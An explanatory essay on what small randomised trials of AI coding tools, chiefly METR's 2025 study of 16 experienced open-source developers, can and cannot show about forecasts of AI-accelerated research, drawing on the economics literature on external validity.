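# Generalising small AI productivity trials to forecasts of AI-accelerated research

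## What has to be true for a small trial to inform a forecast

Randomised trials of AI tools measure how much faster or slower particular people work on particular tasks with AI. Researchers call this change uplift and state it as a ratio to the person's speed or output without AI. Forecasters of AI progress instead want to know the factor by which AI speeds up AI research as a whole, now and over the next few years. Getting from a trial to a forecast takes several inferences, any one of which can fail while the others hold.

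METR, a research organisation that tests what AI systems can do, has studied both AI's effect on individual programmers and the pace of AI development at a company. In July 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reported a trial in which 16 experienced programmers took 19% longer over their tasks when allowed to use AI. Some sixteen months later, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a study of the company that makes the Claude models. According to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice its previous pace.

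In one measurement AI appears to have slowed programmers down, and in the other it appears to have doubled the pace of a company full of programmers. Both can be right. Different people did the work, on different tasks, with tools more than a year apart, and METR measured hours per task in one case and the improvement of AI models in the other. The trial gave a reader in July 2025 a good estimate of how that spring's tools affected one kind of work. To infer anything from it about Anthropic in October 2026, that reader would have needed a further assumption for each of those differences.

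### What random assignment provides

The effect of AI on how long a programmer takes to fix a particular bug is the difference between the time the fix would take with AI and the time it would take without. Nobody can observe both times, because a programmer who has fixed the bug once already knows how to fix it.

Comparing the tasks people chose to do with AI against the tasks they did by hand does not solve this problem. Suppose AI has no effect on task time, easy tasks take two hours and hard ones take ten, and programmers use AI for all the easy tasks and none of the hard ones. The comparison would make AI appear to cut task time by 80%.

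In a randomised trial, chance decides which tasks get the AI. In METR's programmer studies, described in a February update (METR, 2026), developers submitted a description of each task they intended to work on, a random draw assigned the task to an "AI allowed" or an "AI disallowed" group, and the developers recorded how long the work took. The draw does not depend on how hard a task is or how much the developer likes AI, so the two groups contain the same mix of tasks and developers, apart from chance differences. The average time in the AI-disallowed group can therefore be used to estimate how long the AI-allowed tasks would have taken without AI.

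In symbols, let Y_i(1) be the time task i takes with AI allowed and Y_i(0) the time it takes with AI disallowed. The average treatment effect over the n tasks in the trial is

ATE = (1/n) × Σ [Y_i(1) − Y_i(0)]

No single term of that sum can be observed. But the mean time in the AI-allowed group is an unbiased estimate of the average of Y_i(1) over all n tasks, and the mean time in the other group is an unbiased estimate of the average of Y_i(0), so the difference between the two means estimates the average treatment effect. "Unbiased" means correct on average over many repetitions of the draw. The estimate from any one draw will be off by some amount, and the confidence interval shows how large that error could plausibly be.

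The result is an average, so it could be near zero either because AI made no difference or because it halved the time on some tasks and lengthened others. It also measures the effect of being allowed to use AI, so a developer who ignores the tools still counts in the AI-allowed group.

Surveys and benchmarks are cheaper than trials but have a poor record as substitutes. METR (2026) warned against taking the answers to its May survey of AI use at work at face value, because participants in the early-2025 study had overestimated AI's effect on their task time by an average of 40 percentage points. Benchmark scores rise quickly, but in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) consider it unclear how directly those scores translate into productivity when people have to fit the tools into real work.

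A trial has internal validity if its estimate is right for its own people and tasks. Random assignment secures most of this, provided participants finish their assigned tasks and record their time accurately. A trial has external validity if its result also holds for other people, tasks, tools or outcomes, and random assignment does not help with that. METR assigned tasks at random, but it did not select its developers at random from all programmers or from the staff of AI companies. It also could not have sampled tools that did not yet exist. A trial with 16,000 programmers recruited the same way, instead of 16, would have had a narrower confidence interval but would not have solved these problems.

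### Converting between time and speed

Published results come on several scales. If tasks take p% longer with AI (with p negative when they take less time), then

time ratio = 1 + p/100

speed ratio = 1 / time ratio

The time ratio is time with AI divided by time without it. The speed ratio is its inverse, so a value above 1 means AI helped.

| Change in time | Time ratio | Speed ratio | Change in speed |
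|---|---|---|---|
| 19% longer | 1.19 | 0.84 | 16% slower |
| 18% shorter | 0.82 | 1.22 | 22% faster |
| 80% shorter | 0.20 | 5.0 | 400% faster |

The gap between the percentage of time saved and the percentage increase in speed widens as the savings grow. Saving 10% of the time raises speed by only 11%, but going from 80% saved to 90% saved doubles it, from 5 to 10 times the original speed. A modest difference between two large time savings can therefore mean a very large difference in speed.

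Writers mix these scales, sometimes on a single page. METR's February update gives the 2025 result both as a "20% slowdown" and as tasks taking 19% longer. Both phrases refer to time; the loss of speed was 16%. The same update reports "a speedup of -18%" for a group of developers in a later study, where the minus sign marks a fall in time. The central estimate is that those developers were faster, with a speed ratio of 1.22, but a reader could easily mistake the phrase for a second slowdown. Each end of a confidence interval is converted separately, and the lower bound on time gives the upper bound on speed. METR's interval for that group runs from −38% to +9% in time, which is a speed ratio of 0.92 to 1.61.

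A subtler problem is that the average effect can depend on whether it is calculated from times or speeds. If one task takes half as long with AI and another takes 50% longer, the time ratios are 0.5 and 1.5, and their mean of 1.0 suggests no effect. But the speed ratios are 2.0 and 0.67, and their mean of 1.33 suggests a gain of a third. Averaging the logarithms of the ratios and converting back gives a time ratio of 0.87 and a speed ratio of 1.15, which are reciprocals and so describe the same effect.

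### What it means to accelerate AI research

*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a workshop report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, defines AI research and development as scientific and engineering work that improves the capabilities of AI systems. This covers collecting data, devising algorithms and training procedures, designing better hardware and building tools for models to use. Chan and colleagues use a slightly different definition that includes research on safety and security.

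Toner and colleagues divide research work at the leading AI companies into two roles. Research engineers write the code for experiments, keep the experiments from crashing, fix bugs and look for efficiency gains. Research scientists think up hypotheses, interpret unexpected results and decide which ideas deserve the available computing power. A trial in which programmers resolve issues in existing software resembles the engineers' work and provides almost no evidence about the scientists' work. AI may affect the two roles very differently. In April 2026 Anthropic described its acceleration as "concentrated in engineering execution rather than research judgment".

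Research acceleration is the pace of progress with AI divided by what the pace would have been without it, with everything else the same. A value of 2 means that six months of work with AI produces as much progress as a year without it. The pace without AI can't be observed, and unlike in a randomised trial, there is no control group to estimate it from, because nobody has randomly assigned AI companies to work without AI. METR compared Anthropic with its own past, which requires a separate judgement about how much of the change came from AI and how much from other things, such as more computing power or more staff.

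Several groups act on the answer. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at a doubling of the pace of progress, if AI is plausibly the cause. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged it plausible that the company's July models had crossed an early warning threshold. Forecasters use uplift to set their timelines. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, the median forecast for an automated coder would move from four years away to about 1.3 if a fourfold uplift proved real. Chan and colleagues note that policymakers may need such data to decide what companies must report and where to set regulatory thresholds.

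### The links between a trial and a forecast

Inferring research acceleration from a trial takes five steps. Each step converts one quantity into another and is valid only if an assumption holds.

| Link | Quantity going in | Quantity coming out | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial sample to other people and tasks | Speed ratio in the trial | Speed ratio for the people and tasks in the forecast, same tools | Whatever changes AI's effect is present in the same mix, or someone can correct for the difference |
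| Old tools to new | Speed ratio with the trial's tools | Speed ratio with the tools of the forecast period | Someone can measure or extrapolate the effect of the newer tools |
| Time to value | Speed ratio on tasks | Serial researcher uplift | The speed gain covers the whole job, and the extra output is worth having |
| Labour to research output | Serial researcher uplift | Rate of research results, such as better algorithms | The forecaster knows how far other inputs, mainly computing power for experiments, hold researchers back |
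| Research output to the pace of progress | Rate of research results | Research acceleration | The forecaster knows how much progress comes from research and how much from larger training runs |

People most often confuse the quantities in the middle of the table. A trial gives a speed ratio on a set of tasks, and that ratio depends on which tasks are in the set. METR (2026), in a May note on task substitution, separates uplift on old tasks (the work a person would do in a day without AI), uplift on new tasks (the work the person chooses once AI is available) and uplift in value. For example, a programmer might use AI to spend ten minutes building a chart that would have taken a day by hand. The uplift on that new task is enormous, but the uplift in value is small if the chart was barely worth having.

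Serial researcher uplift measures how much AI speeds up the whole job, including meetings, thinking and writing as well as coding. Redwood Research, which calls it "serial labor acceleration", defines it as the X at which a company would be equally happy to keep its AI or to give it up and have every employee do everything X times faster. Making employees X times faster is worth much more than having X times as many of them, because ten people rarely solve a problem ten times as fast as one. The uplift also has no fixed relation to the share of code that AI writes, since AI could write 90% of a company's code without making anyone there ten times faster.

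A large researcher uplift usually produces a smaller research acceleration. Faster researchers still have to wait for experiments to run on a limited stock of computers, and some progress comes from training models with more computing power, which quicker thinking does not supply.

This accounts for much of the apparent disagreement in the field. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, started from Anthropic's report that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Assuming that researchers used to spend half their time coding and that the new code is as good as the old, Kwa calculated a serial researcher uplift of 2.83. A few months earlier, Anthropic had put its own acceleration "well short" of a doubling. The two statements are compatible because Anthropic was describing the overall pace of progress. With the weights that Redwood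 Research suggests for labour and computing power, an uplift of 2.83 for researchers becomes 1.77 for research and development as a whole. So 8, 2.83 and 1.77 could all be accurate figures for the same company, but using the eightfold increase in code to measure AI progress would overstate it by a factor of more than four.

Distinguishing the quantities widens the gap between the trial of 16 programmers and Anthropic's doubling. The trial's speed ratio of 0.84 is near the labour end of the chain and the doubling is at the progress end, so a fair comparison has to convert the doubling into a speedup for individual researchers. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates that if AI was the main cause of the doubling, researchers must be working at roughly 4 to 9 times their old speed, and perhaps 10 times. Redwood Research's weights give a little over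 5. Both estimates rest on rough assumptions about how much computing power matters, but both are far above 0.84. Most of the difference must then come from who did the work, on which tasks and with which tools, or from an error in one of the two measurements.

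## The 2025 trial of experienced open-source developers

In the summer of 2025, one of METR's top priorities was tracking whether AI tools accelerate AI research, according to its *June August 2025 progress report* (2025). Existing studies of programmers were of limited use for this. Becker and colleagues note that laboratory experiments had shown speedups of 21% and 56% with AI, but on artificial tasks. Peng and colleagues, for instance, had asked programmers to write a very basic web server, and models' training data probably included a lot of similar code. Studies of real work had found 14% to 51% more output, but they measured output in lines of code or numbers of code submissions, and AI can raise both without anyone getting more done.

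Becker and colleagues instead timed developers on real tasks that the developers had defined in advance.

### How the trial worked

The researchers recruited developers through their professional networks, Reddit and GitHub, a website where programmers share code. The 16 developers included in the results were regular contributors to large open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to. On average, they had worked on their project for five years and made 1,500 changes to it. The projects included scikit-learn, a popular machine-learning library, and GHC, a compiler for the Haskell programming language. The average project was about ten years old, contained 1.1 million lines of code and had very high standards for accepting new code.

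Each developer first listed real work their project needed, such as bugs to fix and features to add. Where possible, they split bigger jobs into tasks of two hours or less. They forecast how long each task would take with and without AI, and later in the trial they also rated how familiar they were with that kind of work. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI on the task. If they had known the result earlier, they might have described the AI tasks differently or split them into smaller pieces.

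Developers could use any tools they liked, or none, when AI was allowed. When it was not, they could use search engines but not generative AI. They did the tasks in whatever order they preferred and usually recorded their screens. After finishing a task, they submitted the code to the project, where another developer typically reviewed it. They then made any changes the reviewer wanted and reported how many minutes they had actively worked before and after the review, excluding time spent waiting for the reviewer.

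Becker and colleagues paid developers $150 an hour. They considered a bonus per completed task, but worried that developers would split up their work or lower their standards to collect it. Hourly pay gives developers no reason to hurry, which would bias the result if they dawdled more on tasks with AI. Slowness that lengthens tasks with and without AI by the same proportion cancels out in the ratio of completion times.

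Developers mostly used Cursor Pro, a code editor with a built-in AI agent that can search and edit files and run commands. They usually used it with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet or Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The researchers provided subscriptions and gave each developer basic training during a half-hour call. Developers did most of the work in February and March 2025.

### From task times to a 19% slowdown

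Developers completed 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without, at an average of two hours each. To estimate AI's effect, Becker and colleagues fitted this equation to the results:

log T_i = α + β × AI_i + δ × log F_i + ε_i

T_i is the time task i took. AI_i is 1 if the developer could use AI and 0 otherwise. F_i is the developer's forecast of how long the task would take without AI, and ε_i is the remaining variation. The time ratio is exp(β).

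The logarithms keep a few very long tasks from dominating the estimate. They also make the effect proportional, so four extra minutes on a 20-minute task count the same as 20 extra minutes on a 100-minute task. Reading exp(β) as a ratio of average times requires the leftover variation to be similar in both groups. If AI made task times more erratic as well as longer, the ratio of the averages would differ somewhat from exp(β).

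The regression includes the forecast because tasks differ enormously in difficulty, and this variation would otherwise obscure much of AI's effect. Developers made their forecasts before the coin flip, so the forecasts cannot reflect whether they got to use AI. The adjustment made a big difference in this trial because the AI tasks were, by chance, slightly harder, with an average forecast of 116 minutes against 106 for the others. Dividing the average times gives a 34% increase, while the regression gives 19%.

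METR later restated the 95% confidence interval as 2% to 39% longer with AI, which is a speed ratio of 0.72 to 0.98. AI could have had anything from almost no effect to a loss of more than a quarter of the developers' speed.

That interval also accounts only for random variation between tasks, which is appropriate for estimating how AI affected these 16 developers. An interval for similar developers in general must also allow for the possibility that another 16 would have responded differently. Becker and colleagues tried this by repeatedly drawing developers at random from their own sample, then drawing tasks from each, and the interval became somewhat wider. The lower end of the original interval was only 2%, so it would not have to extend much further to include zero.

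### What people believed

Nearly everyone expected AI to save a good deal of time, including the developers who had just spent weeks using it.

| Source of the estimate | Change in time with AI | Speed ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Developers, before starting | 24% shorter | 1.32 |
| Developers, after finishing | 20% shorter | 1.25 |
| 34 economics experts | 39% shorter | 1.64 |
| 54 machine-learning experts | 38% shorter | 1.61 |
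| Measured in the trial | 19% longer | 0.84 |

The experts had detailed information about the projects, the trial's design and the developers' experience with AI tools. They could also earn up to $50, or in some cases $100, for an accurate answer.

METR considers this gap a more robust finding than the slowdown and expects it to hold in more settings. Even if the true effect were at the favourable end of the interval, with tasks taking 2% longer, the developers' belief that they had saved 20% would still be wrong by 22 percentage points. For this reason, METR considered leading its announcement with the overestimate. It decided that this would give too little weight to the slowdown, which it had measured and which was hard to reconcile with its own research on how capable AI agents had become.

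The developers' forecasts were informative about how long tasks would take. The correlation between forecast and actual time was 0.64 for tasks with AI and 0.59 for tasks without. Recht (2025), in *Are developers finally out of a job*, nevertheless took the trial as evidence that even experts aren't great at predicting how long tasks will take. The developers also had some idea of where AI would help. Becker and colleagues found no slowdown on the tasks where developers predicted the biggest savings, those of at least a third of the time. But the developers got the overall level of savings wrong, and that is the part a forecaster would most like to take from a survey.

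### Why AI might have slowed these developers down

The slowdown is puzzling because nobody had to use AI. A developer who noticed that the tools were wasting time could have stopped using them, which should have kept the loss close to zero. Developers may have carried on because they mistakenly believed AI was helping. Some may also have found the work easier with AI and not minded if it took longer. After the trial, 69% kept using Cursor.

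Becker and colleagues labelled 143 hours of screen recordings to see how developers spent their time, and analysed the 84 hours that passed their quality checks. With AI allowed, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking for information. They spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up AI output and 4% waiting for the AI to respond, plus some time writing prompts. They were also idle somewhat more often. *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study* describes one participant's habit of looking at social media while a prompt ran and staying there long after it had finished, though less so during the trial.

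The researchers then went through 21 possible causes. They judged five likely to have contributed:

| Likely cause | Main evidence |
|---|---|
| Developers overestimated AI's usefulness | Their forecasts and their estimates afterwards |
| Developers knew their projects very well | Larger slowdowns on familiar kinds of task and on tasks that needed little outside reference material |
| The projects were large and complex | Developers' reports of AI breaking unrelated code or failing to edit big files |
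| AI output was unreliable | Developers accepted fewer than 44% of AI suggestions, and 56% often had to make major changes to the code |
| AI lacked unwritten knowledge of the project | Developers' reports of AI putting changes in the wrong place or missing special cases |

Several of these are candidate effect modifiers, which are features of a person, task or setting that change the size or direction of AI's effect. Familiarity is the best supported. One developer who had never used a particular feature of the version-control software Git estimated that AI had saved three hours on it. Another, who maintained a very specialised part of a project, thought AI had no chance of doing better there. If familiarity matters this much, the same tools could have helped these developers on a project that was new to them.

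But the evidence on each cause is weak, and Becker and colleagues call it speculative. To test a possible modifier X, such as whether the task is familiar, they added two terms to the regression:

log T_i = α + β₁ × AI_i + β₂ × X_i + β₃ × (AI_i × X_i) + δ × log F_i + ε_i

The time ratio is exp(β₁) for unfamiliar tasks and exp(β₁ + β₃) for familiar ones, so β₃ captures the difference, which is much harder to estimate than the overall effect. The headline interval implies a standard error of about 0.08 on β. If the 246 tasks are split into two equal groups, the standard error of the difference between them is about twice as large, so the estimated time ratio would have to be roughly 36% higher in one group than in the other for a 95% interval to exclude no difference. For familiarity, which developers rated for only about half of the tasks, it would have to be about 55% higher. With 21 causes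 under consideration, a few are likely to look important by chance.

The effects of developers' characteristics are even harder to assess because the trial had only 16 developers. Excluding the three who failed to finish some of their AI-free tasks raised the estimated slowdown from 19% to 42%, while excluding everyone with any unfinished task gave an estimate of 21%. The effect of project size is hard to assess because the trial included no small, new projects for comparison. The evidence that project size matters comes from developers' comments and from the larger gains in other researchers' experiments with simple tasks.

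It was unclear whether ten other factors contributed to the slowdown. For example, developers may have overused AI because they knew they were in an experiment, or done more work than the task required. They wrote 47% more code per hour of forecast time on the AI tasks, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.16). Developers who said AI had led them to expand their tasks were slowed down less than the others, the opposite of what we would expect if extra work caused the slowdown. It is also unclear whether better prompting, or having the AI produce many attempts and choose the best, would have changed the result.

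Becker and colleagues considered the last six causes unlikely. Among developers who used similar editors with and without AI, the slowdown was 24%, so an unfamiliar editor probably didn't cause it. Few developers broke the rules, since AI was used in 3 of 54 labelled recordings where it was forbidden. Errors in self-reported times don't explain the slowdown either, because on the tasks with usable recordings it was 25% by recording length and 24% by the developers' own reports. Most developers had used what were then the leading models.

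### Objections and replies

Much of the criticism concerned the developers' lack of practice with the tools. Only 44% had used Cursor before the trial. The programmer and blogger Willison suggested that AI coding tools have a steep learning curve and that most of the participants were still at the start of it. The one developer with more than 50 hours of Cursor experience had taken about 25% less time with AI, which seemed to offer some support for this view.

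Nate Rush, who led the trial with Joel Becker, replied to Willison that earlier studies had found speedups among developers who had no more experience with their tools than the developers in this trial. A lack of practice therefore can't easily explain why this trial came out differently. More than 90% of the developers had already used language models. Before the results came in, most outside reviewers who raised experience had asked only about prompting. The developers showed no clear improvement over their first 30 to 50 hours with Cursor, and excluding each developer's first eight AI tasks made little difference to the result.

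Rush conceded that some skills might take hundreds of hours to learn, and the trial provides almost no evidence about those. The evidence from the heavily practised developer has also weakened. After publication, a second developer, who was slower with AI, told the researchers about an error in their reported experience: they had used Cursor for more than 100 hours before the trial. With both included, Becker and colleagues estimate an effect of roughly zero for people with over 50 hours of practice, but two people with opposite results are too few to settle the matter. Heavy users may also get worse at programming without AI, in which case a trial would show a bigger speedup for them even if they were no faster with AI than anyone else.

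METR is confident that it measured the effect correctly for these 16 developers and ran many alternative analyses to check, but those analyses can't make up for the small sample. Recht had little patience for them and would have preferred a simple file of developers, conditions and times that anyone could analyse. METR has since published the data. Recht considered the trial no better or worse than most quantitative social science, but still thought it reasonable to conclude that people are far too optimistic about AI's productivity gains.

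Developers who depended on AI may also have stayed away because taking part meant giving it up for half their tasks. Nobody raised this during recruitment, though one participant said afterwards that they would probably not take part again for that reason. This selection problem became much more serious in METR's follow-up trial later in 2025.

Other critics pointed out that the projects were unusual, and METR largely agrees. For its *Research Update* (2025), METR gave 18 of the trial's tasks to an AI agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with no human help. The agent's code passed the project's tests 38% of the time. METR reviewed 15 of the agent's attempts by hand and found none that the project could have accepted unchanged. Even the four that passed the tests lacked adequate tests of their own, and most also had poor documentation or formatting. METR estimated that a person would need an average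 of 26 minutes to fix each of these four, compared with the roughly 80 minutes the original developers had spent on the tasks.

This helps explain how a capable model could fail to save time. METR had separately estimated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet could complete software tasks that take people about an hour with a 50% success rate, but it had scored those tasks automatically. A researcher at an AI company who needs a script for a single experiment may not care about documentation, and could use code that falls short of these projects' standards. So quality standards may also affect how much time AI saves. The evidence for this is thin too, since 15 of the 18 tasks came from one project, and the code was judged by METR's staff rather than the project's maintainers.

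### What METR said the trial does not show

Becker and colleagues expected people to overgeneralise and listed six claims for which the trial provides no evidence:

- that AI fails to speed up many or most software developers
- that AI fails to speed up people in work other than software development
- that AI will fail to speed up these same developers in the near future
- that nobody could use the existing tools well enough to get a speedup in this setting
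- that developers with much more AI experience would see no speedup
- that AI slowed these developers down on every task

Their own results gave some reason to take the last of these seriously, because a quarter of the developers appeared to be faster with AI. The researchers also thought it plausible that AI would soon significantly speed up even experienced developers on large projects. The agents were already getting the core of many tasks right, which models from a year or two earlier could not do.

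## Why a sound trial result may not hold elsewhere

Becker and colleagues listed six conclusions that readers should not draw from their trial. Economists and philosophers have long argued over how much anyone can learn from a randomised trial about people who did not take part in it. Most of their examples are programmes for schools, clinics and poor households, areas where governments often want to copy something that worked elsewhere.

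Cartwright (2007) described the ideal trial as a deduction in which, if the trial meets its assumptions, a positive result implies that the treatment caused the outcome. But the deduction covers only the trial itself, a limit that Cartwright called "narrowness of scope". Deaton and Cartwright (2018) extended this point, arguing that a good trial shows that a treatment worked somewhere, for some people, but that random assignment provides no reason to expect the same effect anywhere else, so that expectation needs a separate argument. In their view, researchers take great care over the trial but very little over this argument, which often amounts to asserting that the new setting is similar.

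### Support factors

Most treatments work only in combination with other things, which Deaton and Cartwright call support factors. In simplified form, their model is

Y_i = θ(w_i) × T_i + U_i

Y_i is the outcome for person i. T_i is 1 if that person gets the treatment and 0 otherwise, and U_i is everything else that affects the outcome. w_i lists the person's support factors, and θ(w_i) is the treatment's effect given those factors. The average treatment effect is the mean of θ(w_i), so it differs between two populations unless their support factors happen to give the same mean.

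Suppose a government pays parents to have their children vaccinated at a clinic. The payment raises the vaccination rate by 40 percentage points among families who live near a working clinic and has no effect on other families. If 90% of the families in a trial live near a working clinic, the average effect in the trial is 36 points. In a region where only 25% do, the same payment would raise the rate by 10 points.

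Payments of this kind, known as conditional cash transfers, have worked in many countries. Deaton and Cartwright think this is because the support factors for these payments are common. Parents generally want money and don't object to schools or vaccines, schools and clinics are often within reach, and the agency running the scheme usually cares whether it works. Even so, Deaton and Cartwright cite 29 estimates of the effect on school attendance that range from a fall of 8 percentage points to a rise of 38.

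Even many successful repetitions of a trial do not establish that its result will hold elsewhere. Deaton and Cartwright illustrate this with Bertrand Russell's example of a chicken that sees the farmer bring food every morning and expects this to continue, until the farmer wrings its neck at Christmas. The chicken was mistaken because it did not know why the farmer was feeding it. A randomised trial of the farmer's visits would have led to the same conclusion.

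Expanding a programme can also remove a support factor that was present in every small trial. Deaton and Cartwright imagine a trial that correctly finds that a new way of using fertiliser raises cocoa farmers' yields and incomes. The rise in incomes depends on a stable cocoa price. If every cocoa farmer adopts the method, the price will fall, and since people don't buy much more cocoa when it gets cheaper, farmers' incomes will probably fall too.

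### The extrapolator's circle

Everyone understands why a clinic matters in the vaccination example, but often nobody knows which features of a setting make a treatment work. The philosopher Daniel Steel calls this problem the extrapolator's circle in *Across the Boundaries* (2008). To apply a trial's result to a target setting, a researcher has to know that the trial setting and the target are alike in the ways that matter to the treatment. But finding that out seems to require knowing how the treatment works in the target, and a researcher who already knew that would not need the trial.

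Steel's solution is to compare the two settings only at the steps where they are most likely to differ. The researcher first works out the chain of events between treatment and outcome in the setting that is easy to study, then checks those steps in the target. If any earlier difference would show up at a later step, checking the later step is enough. Steel's main example is aflatoxin, a mould toxin that causes liver cancer in rats but much less readily in mice. Researchers compared how the livers of rats, mice and people process the toxin, and people resembled rats more closely at the important steps. This gave them a reason to expect cancer in people without running the experiment on people.

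This approach works when researchers understand the causal chain well and can observe its steps in the target setting. It is better at predicting whether an effect will occur than how large it will be, but forecasters usually need to know the size.

Another proposal, from the computer scientists Judea Pearl and Elias Bareinboim, is to state which causal facts the two settings share and derive mathematically what follows for the target setting. Deaton and Cartwright endorse an objection from the economist Seán Muller. Researchers run randomised trials so that they don't have to specify the whole causal structure in advance, but Pearl and Bareinboim's method requires them to specify it. On this view, the benefit of random assignment disappears once someone uses the result elsewhere. An unbiased estimate is still a better starting point than a biased one, so that conclusion seems too strong,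 but Muller is right that randomisation does nothing to support the added assumptions.

Easily gathered evidence from the target setting can help show whether a trial's result applies there, even if it isn't conclusive. *Context Matters for Size* (Pritchett and Sandefur, 2013) suggests comparing non-experimental data from the trial setting and the target setting. The trial is more likely to apply if the people who choose the treatment differ from those who don't in the same way in both settings, and if simple comparisons of the two groups' outcomes also give similar results. If these patterns differ between the settings, the trial's estimate deserves less weight.

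### What happens when researchers import a trial result

Pritchett and Sandefur also asked whether a policymaker should prefer a rigorous estimate from another country or a possibly biased one from their own. Any non-experimental estimate combines the true effect with selection bias, which arises when people who get the treatment differ from those who don't:

non-experimental estimate = true effect + selection bias + sampling error

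Non-experimental estimates of how class size affects test scores vary widely between countries. Anyone who applies one trial's result everywhere must therefore believe that the true effect is constant and that differences in selection bias explain all the variation. Researchers who apply trial results elsewhere rarely give any reason to believe this. Pritchett and Sandefur call the position "logically incoherent", but "unsupported" is more accurate, since they accept that the bias could in principle vary while the effect stays constant.

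Ignoring sampling error, Pritchett and Sandefur compare the local estimate's error, which is its bias, with the imported estimate's error, which is the difference between the true effects in the two places. For class size, they compare a trial in Tennessee with one in India. The figures below are for adding ten pupils to a class, in standard deviations of test scores.

| Estimate | Effect on scores | Error as an estimate for India | Squared error |
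|---|---|---|---|
| Indian trial | +0.064 | (benchmark) | (benchmark) |
| Indian non-experimental data | +0.027 | 0.037 | 0.0014 |
| Tennessee trial | −0.27 | 0.334 | 0.112 |

By this measure, applying the American result to India produces an error nine times as large as relying on local data, or about 80 times as large when squared. The comparison is uncertain because the Indian trial's estimate is not statistically distinguishable from zero, although the local data would still give a much smaller error if the true effect were zero. In Tennessee, researchers also randomly assigned teachers and pupils to small or regular classes, whereas in India an extra teacher took the 20 weakest pupils out of class for half the day. This difference in treatment, rather than country, may explain some of the gap. Pritchett and Sandefur describe the exercise as illustrative because so few studies provide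 both kinds of estimate.

The same pattern appeared in four other sets of studies on education and earnings. *Learning from Experiments When Context Matters* (Pritchett and Sandefur, 2015) extended the comparison to microcredit and migration, and local non-experimental evidence again had a lower error than trial results from other places. The microcredit result may overstate the problem, because a later re-analysis described in VoxDev's *Understanding the average effect of microcredit* attributed about 60% of the variation between trials to sampling variation.

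An American energy-saving programme provides a cleaner test because it includes far more trials of nearly the same treatment. The company Opower sends households a two-page letter that compares their electricity use with their neighbours' and suggests ways to save energy. Allcott (2015), in *Site Selection Bias in Program Evaluation*, analysed 111 randomised trials of these letters, covering 8.6 million households. He used detailed data on about 508,000 households at the first ten sites to predict the average effect at the next 101.

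In the first ten trials, the letters cut electricity use by an average of about 1.7%, compared with 1.26% at the later sites. Allcott tried two standard methods of adjusting for differences between the households, and they overestimated the later effect by 0.41 and 0.66 percentage points, or roughly a third and a half of its actual size. The second method did worse than making no adjustment. Homes with electric heating respond more to the letters and were three times as common at the later sites, so the method predicted a larger effect there, but the actual effect was smaller. The predictions for individual sites did not correlate with the actual results.

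Allcott calls this site selection bias, because the places that run a trial, or run it first, differ systematically from those that come later. Electricity companies in environmentally minded areas adopted the programme sooner, and their customers responded more. Many companies also began with the households that used the most electricity, who had more to cut, before expanding to everyone else. Starting where a programme works best is sensible, but it meant that all ten trials, though accurate for their own sites, overestimated the effect in the rest of the country. An earlier academic study of about 300 homes in a wealthy Californian suburb found effects three to six times larger than those in Opower's first ten trials.

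The same thing happens in medicine. Allcott describes two large trials of an operation to clear the carotid artery in the neck. Both admitted only experienced surgeons and hospitals with low death rates. After the trials showed the operation to be relatively effective, its use nearly doubled, and death rates were significantly higher at hospitals outside the trials. Selection can also make a trial understate a treatment's effect. An organisation keen to test new ideas may already run several good programmes, leaving little for a new one to improve.

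Allcott nevertheless rejects replacing trials with local non-experimental data. For the energy letters, importing trial results from other sites gave smaller errors than non-experimental estimates from the same site, the opposite of what Pritchett and Sandefur found for class size. This difference makes sense because the letters were nearly identical everywhere and their effects, though varied, were all between 0.5% and 2.6%. A before-and-after comparison can easily miss an effect that small, because electricity use also changes with the weather and many other factors. Imported trials are the better guide only when selection bias is large compared with the variation between settings.

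In both of these cases, the people or places in the trial differed from those in the target. In Kenya, having a different organisation run the programme was enough to change the result. *Scaling Up What Works*, by Bold, Kimenyi and colleagues, reports parallel trials of contract teachers, who are extra teachers hired on short-term contracts to reduce class sizes and strengthen teachers' incentive to perform. Either a non-governmental organisation (NGO) or the Kenyan government managed the teachers. The trials covered 192 government primary schools in 2010 and 2011, according to J-PAL's *The Effect of a Contract Teacher Program Scale-up on Student Learning*. The NGO's version raised test scores in a variety of settings, while the government's had no effect. Bold and colleagues attribute the difference to implementation problems and to political forces that the expansion set off.

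Adjusting for the pupils' age, income or ability would not have predicted this, because the support factor was a feature of the organisation. Pritchett and Sandefur similarly argue that, in many important cases in economics, effects vary because of features of a whole institution or economy. Everyone in a single-site trial shares those features, so the trial cannot measure how much they matter, however many people take part.

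### Replies to the critique

The economist Guido Imbens, a prominent defender of randomised trials, responds to Deaton and Cartwright in *Comments On* (Imbens, 2018). Imbens accepts that experiments have limits and cannot easily answer some questions, but worries that Deaton and Cartwright's critique will distract researchers from whether their estimates are causal at all. Economists were much less careful about this before the mid-1980s, and Imbens considers the improvement a major achievement. Imbens had already defended both the focus on internal validity and the effort to state clearly which population an estimate applies to in *Better LATE Than Nothing* (Imbens, 2009).

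This is a good reason to keep running trials. If Becker and colleagues had relied on what their developers believed, they would have reported a speedup, and a forecaster would have started from the wrong number. But Imbens's argument is little help in applying the estimate to another population.

The economists Abhijit Banerjee, Sylvain Chassang and Erik Snowberg concede that advice about other settings is "unavoidably subjective", in words quoted on a World Bank blog. They propose that experimenters give the advice anyway, as "structured speculation". They want experimenters to label it clearly as speculation, consider other settings systematically, and make predictions precise enough for later evidence to refute. For example, an experimenter might predict that a programme will be at least twice as effective in cities as in villages.

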